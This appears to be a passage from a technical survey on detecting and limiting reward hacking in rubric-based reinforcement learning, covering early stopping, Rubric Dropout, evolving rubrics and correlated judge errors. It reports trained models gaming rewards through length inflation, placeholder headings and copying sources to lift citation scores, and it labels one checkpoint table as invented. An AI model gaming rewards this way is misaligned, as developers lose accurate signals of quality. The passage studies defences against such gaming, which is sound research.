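Reading outputs also helps developers fix problems in training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how developers regularly audited what AI agents did during training to find and fix weaknesses in the training tasks. They also gave zero reward for confirmed cheating, which stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run.

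Longer responses can account for all of an apparent gain in quality. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on human-written rubrics. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but after correction for length it barely changed, from 28.2% to 28.0%.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives some evidence for stopping early. In its experiments, training ended when a statistical detector flagged reward hacking, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from full training, with or without a KL penalty. The self-internalisation gap is another signal that takes little compute to measure.

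### Five invented checkpoints

The numbers in this table are invented. A policy trains on a reward for complete, readable summaries. At each checkpoint, people check 400 summaries for false claims and compare some of them with summaries of equal length from the starting model. The starting model's summaries are accurate 82% of the time.

| Checkpoint | Reward | Accurate summaries | Preferred at equal length | Average words |
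|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 84% | 54% | 52 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 88% | 60% | 55 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 91% | 63% | 58 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 87% | 61% | 66 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 79% | 48% | 81 |

Before training, the team decided to stop once accuracy had stayed below its best value for two checkpoints in a row. It would then keep the most accurate checkpoint if people preferred its summaries to the starting model's. The team therefore stops after checkpoint 5 and keeps checkpoint 3. If it had chosen by reward, it would have kept checkpoint 5, which is less accurate than the starting model.

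Waiting for a second low result reduces the risk of reacting to noise. With 400 summaries per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference between 91% and 87% is about 2.2 percentage points, so that four-point drop could still be noise. The drop from 91% to 79% is nearly five standard errors and is very unlikely to be noise. Checkpoints 2 and 3 are too close to separate on accuracy alone, but checkpoint 3 also does slightly better in the comparisons. Waiting uses some extra computation but loses no quality, because the team has saved the earlier checkpoints.

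The reward is sometimes less misleading than this. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) found that higher training reward usually went with better test results within a single run, but the model with the highest training reward across runs was not necessarily the best.

### Hiding part of the rubric at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this kind of monitoring in *Rubric Dropout* to test a way of making rubrics harder to exploit. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, which averaged about 30 criteria, and science rubrics, which averaged about 27. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to separate test questions, which had their own rubrics. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which is too expensive for grading every training output.

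Yang and colleagues infer hacking when one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, regardless of the size of the gap between them. A judge that is simply more lenient gives scores that are higher by a constant amount, which cannot make the two sets of scores move in opposite directions. However, a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still cause a false alarm.

In medicine, the largest model's scores from both judges rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science they all reached the length limit.

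Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria, such as 30% or 50%, from the reward at each training step. If $m_k$ is 1 when criterion $k$ stays and 0 when it is hidden, the reward is

$$\tilde r(y)=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k(y)}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

with $w_k$ the weight and $c_k(y)$ the judge's verdict, as before. At least three criteria always stay. All 16 answers to a question face the same criteria, since otherwise GRPO could not compare them fairly. The next step draws a new selection, and testing always uses the full rubric.

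Suppose one answer leads the rest of its group by four points because of a trick that satisfies a single criterion worth four, while another leads by four because it does better on four criteria worth one each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being hidden at each step, both leads average two points. But the trick earns nothing on half the steps, while the broadly better answer loses its whole lead on only one step in 16. Hiding criteria therefore makes the trick's lead less reliable than the broader one, even though the two have the same average. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

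The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, as a percentage.

| Model size | Medicine, full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | Science, full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

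The method needs no extra calls to the judge, and the reward on the full rubric stayed close to its usual level. For the largest model in science, hiding half the criteria also cut the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5%. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria brought the score slightly below that of the full rubric.

The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones. Nearly every result comes from a single run. The exception is the four-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria hidden, which scored 26.2 on its first run and 23.1 on its second. The second score is about the same as with the full rubric, so the largest medical gain in the table disappeared when the run was repeated.

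Dropout also slows the decline without preventing it. The largest model's peak scores were similar with and without dropout, at 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine and 69.8% and 67.5% in science. With half the criteria hidden, its average science score late in training was 57.4%, ten points below the peak of the run with the full rubric. A developer who can afford an independent judge gains more by keeping the best checkpoint than by using dropout and training to the end. Dropout is most useful when good checks are too expensive to run often.

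Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways. If two criteria both ask for clear organisation, hiding each independently with a 50% chance removes the requirement on only a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group together. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the repeated medical runs. When only the first run of each method is compared, grouping scored 1.1 points lower than hiding criteria separately.

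### New criteria from pairs of answers

Early stopping and dropout both leave the rubric's content unchanged. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes how a fixed rubric can fail early in training, when it may be so strict that all answers score badly, and later, when so many answers meet its criteria that it no longer separates good answers from better ones. In either case, the scores differ too little to give GRPO much to train on.

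Rezaei and colleagues add criteria as the policy changes. For each question in a training step:

1. The current policy writes answers, and so does a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, reads eight pairs of answers together with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover, including signs of gaming, and turns them into weighted criteria.
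3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge grades the current policy's answers on the human-written criteria and the new ones together.

One of their examples asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets the full score, and one that usefully explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets nothing extra. Comparing the answers can reveal both omissions in the rubric.

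Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. This result supports adding criteria that people care about, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model will find them.

They compared the method with several baselines. All figures are win rates in per cent, and every row after the third adds criteria to the human-written rubrics.

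| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| One overall score from a judge | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With criteria from pairs, starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
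| With criteria from pairs, previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers worked better than criteria drawn from single answers, probably because a difference between two answers is easier to notice than a fault in one. They raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone, but by at most 3.5 points after the correction for length. In a separate run on expert questions, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

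o3-mini is prompted to use only positive weights, so a new criterion can penalise a fault only by rewarding its absence. Some new criteria rewarded concise answers, but others rewarded additional material, such as an economic analysis and advice on larger-scale production for a question about making a chemical economically. Criteria like these could recreate the bias towards inclusion that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics.

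### Rubrics that evolve during training

Shao and colleagues revised rubrics while training DR Tulu, an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searches for material on each question and uses it to write criteria that apply throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads eight new answers with their search results and proposes additional criteria. Some reward strengths or facts that the rubric does not yet cover, and others penalise undesirable behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score.

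To limit computation, the system discards any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps at most five per question.

In experiments with fixed rubrics, each run for 500 steps, the results depended on the source of the criteria. Criteria written without a search raised the score on one test of scientific answers from 73.4 to 83.2, but lowered the scores on the other three tests by 1.8 to 2.7 points. The average still rose from 54.7 to 55.6, so the average alone would not have revealed this clear case of partial optimisation. Criteria based on a search gave an average of 56.7, and only one test score fell by more than a tenth of a point.

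Evolving criteria raised the average by up to two points in longer runs, and the advantage grew with training. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of that gain came from other parts of the method. The rubrics did not depend on a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the rubrics and graded answers against them, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared to 59.6 when the GPT models did this.

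Discarding criteria that don't separate the answers can remove ones the model still fails to meet. If all eight answers copy their sources, they all fail the criterion against copying, and the system removes it. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace only criteria that every answer fully meets and keep those that every answer fails. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write video scripts and graded the results on twelve fixed measures. Over four runs, the average score was 71.98 with fixed rubrics, 73.96 when new criteria targeted desired qualities, and 75.80 when they targeted observed flaws.

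In the same experiment, an adapted version of DR Tulu's method scored 70.37, lower than fixed rubrics, so revising the reward does not always improve results. Tian and colleagues adapted the method themselves, and a version tuned by its inventors might have done better. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, which could have favoured Tian and colleagues' own method, although human readers also preferred that method's scripts.

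The timing of reward revisions may also matter. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrain their rubric writer only when rewards stay saturated. They report better results on all eight tasks than the strongest method with a fixed schedule.

None of these methods has the guarantee that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for updating a proxy. Revision also makes the reward harder to interpret. A reward of 0.7 means something different under today's rubric than it did under last week's, so developers need held-out measures that stay fixed.

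### What the checks can miss

A held-out measure gradually becomes a target if developers keep using it to make choices. Suppose every checkpoint is really 88% accurate and the team measures each on 400 fresh summaries. By chance alone, the best of five checkpoints will appear about 1.9 points better than it is, and the best of 50 about 3.7 points better. Teams can correct for this by measuring the chosen checkpoint on articles that played no part in the choice. The problem is worse if they also adjust the reward until the held-out score improves, because they are then indirectly training the policy on that measure. If they add a held-out quality to the reward, it is no longer held out, and they need a new one to replace it.

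An independent judge may make the same mistakes as the training judge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many truly independent judges a group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges based on five small open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel also consisted of three leading models from different companies, so its agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

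Errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a group that mixes the two gives more independent evidence, but its verdicts are not always better. The majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that model judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. Human ratings on a small sample can reveal these shared errors if the raters know the subject or have time to check.

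A quality that nobody has thought of is in neither the reward nor the held-out list. For example, no one at OpenAI was counting uses of the word "goblin" when it began to spread. Comparing pairs of answers can reveal such a quality, but only if the two answers differ in it and the reader notices. A habit that grows slowly barely changes from one training step to the next, so it is easier to find by comparing current outputs with those of the starting model. That comparison will not show a fault the starting model already had.
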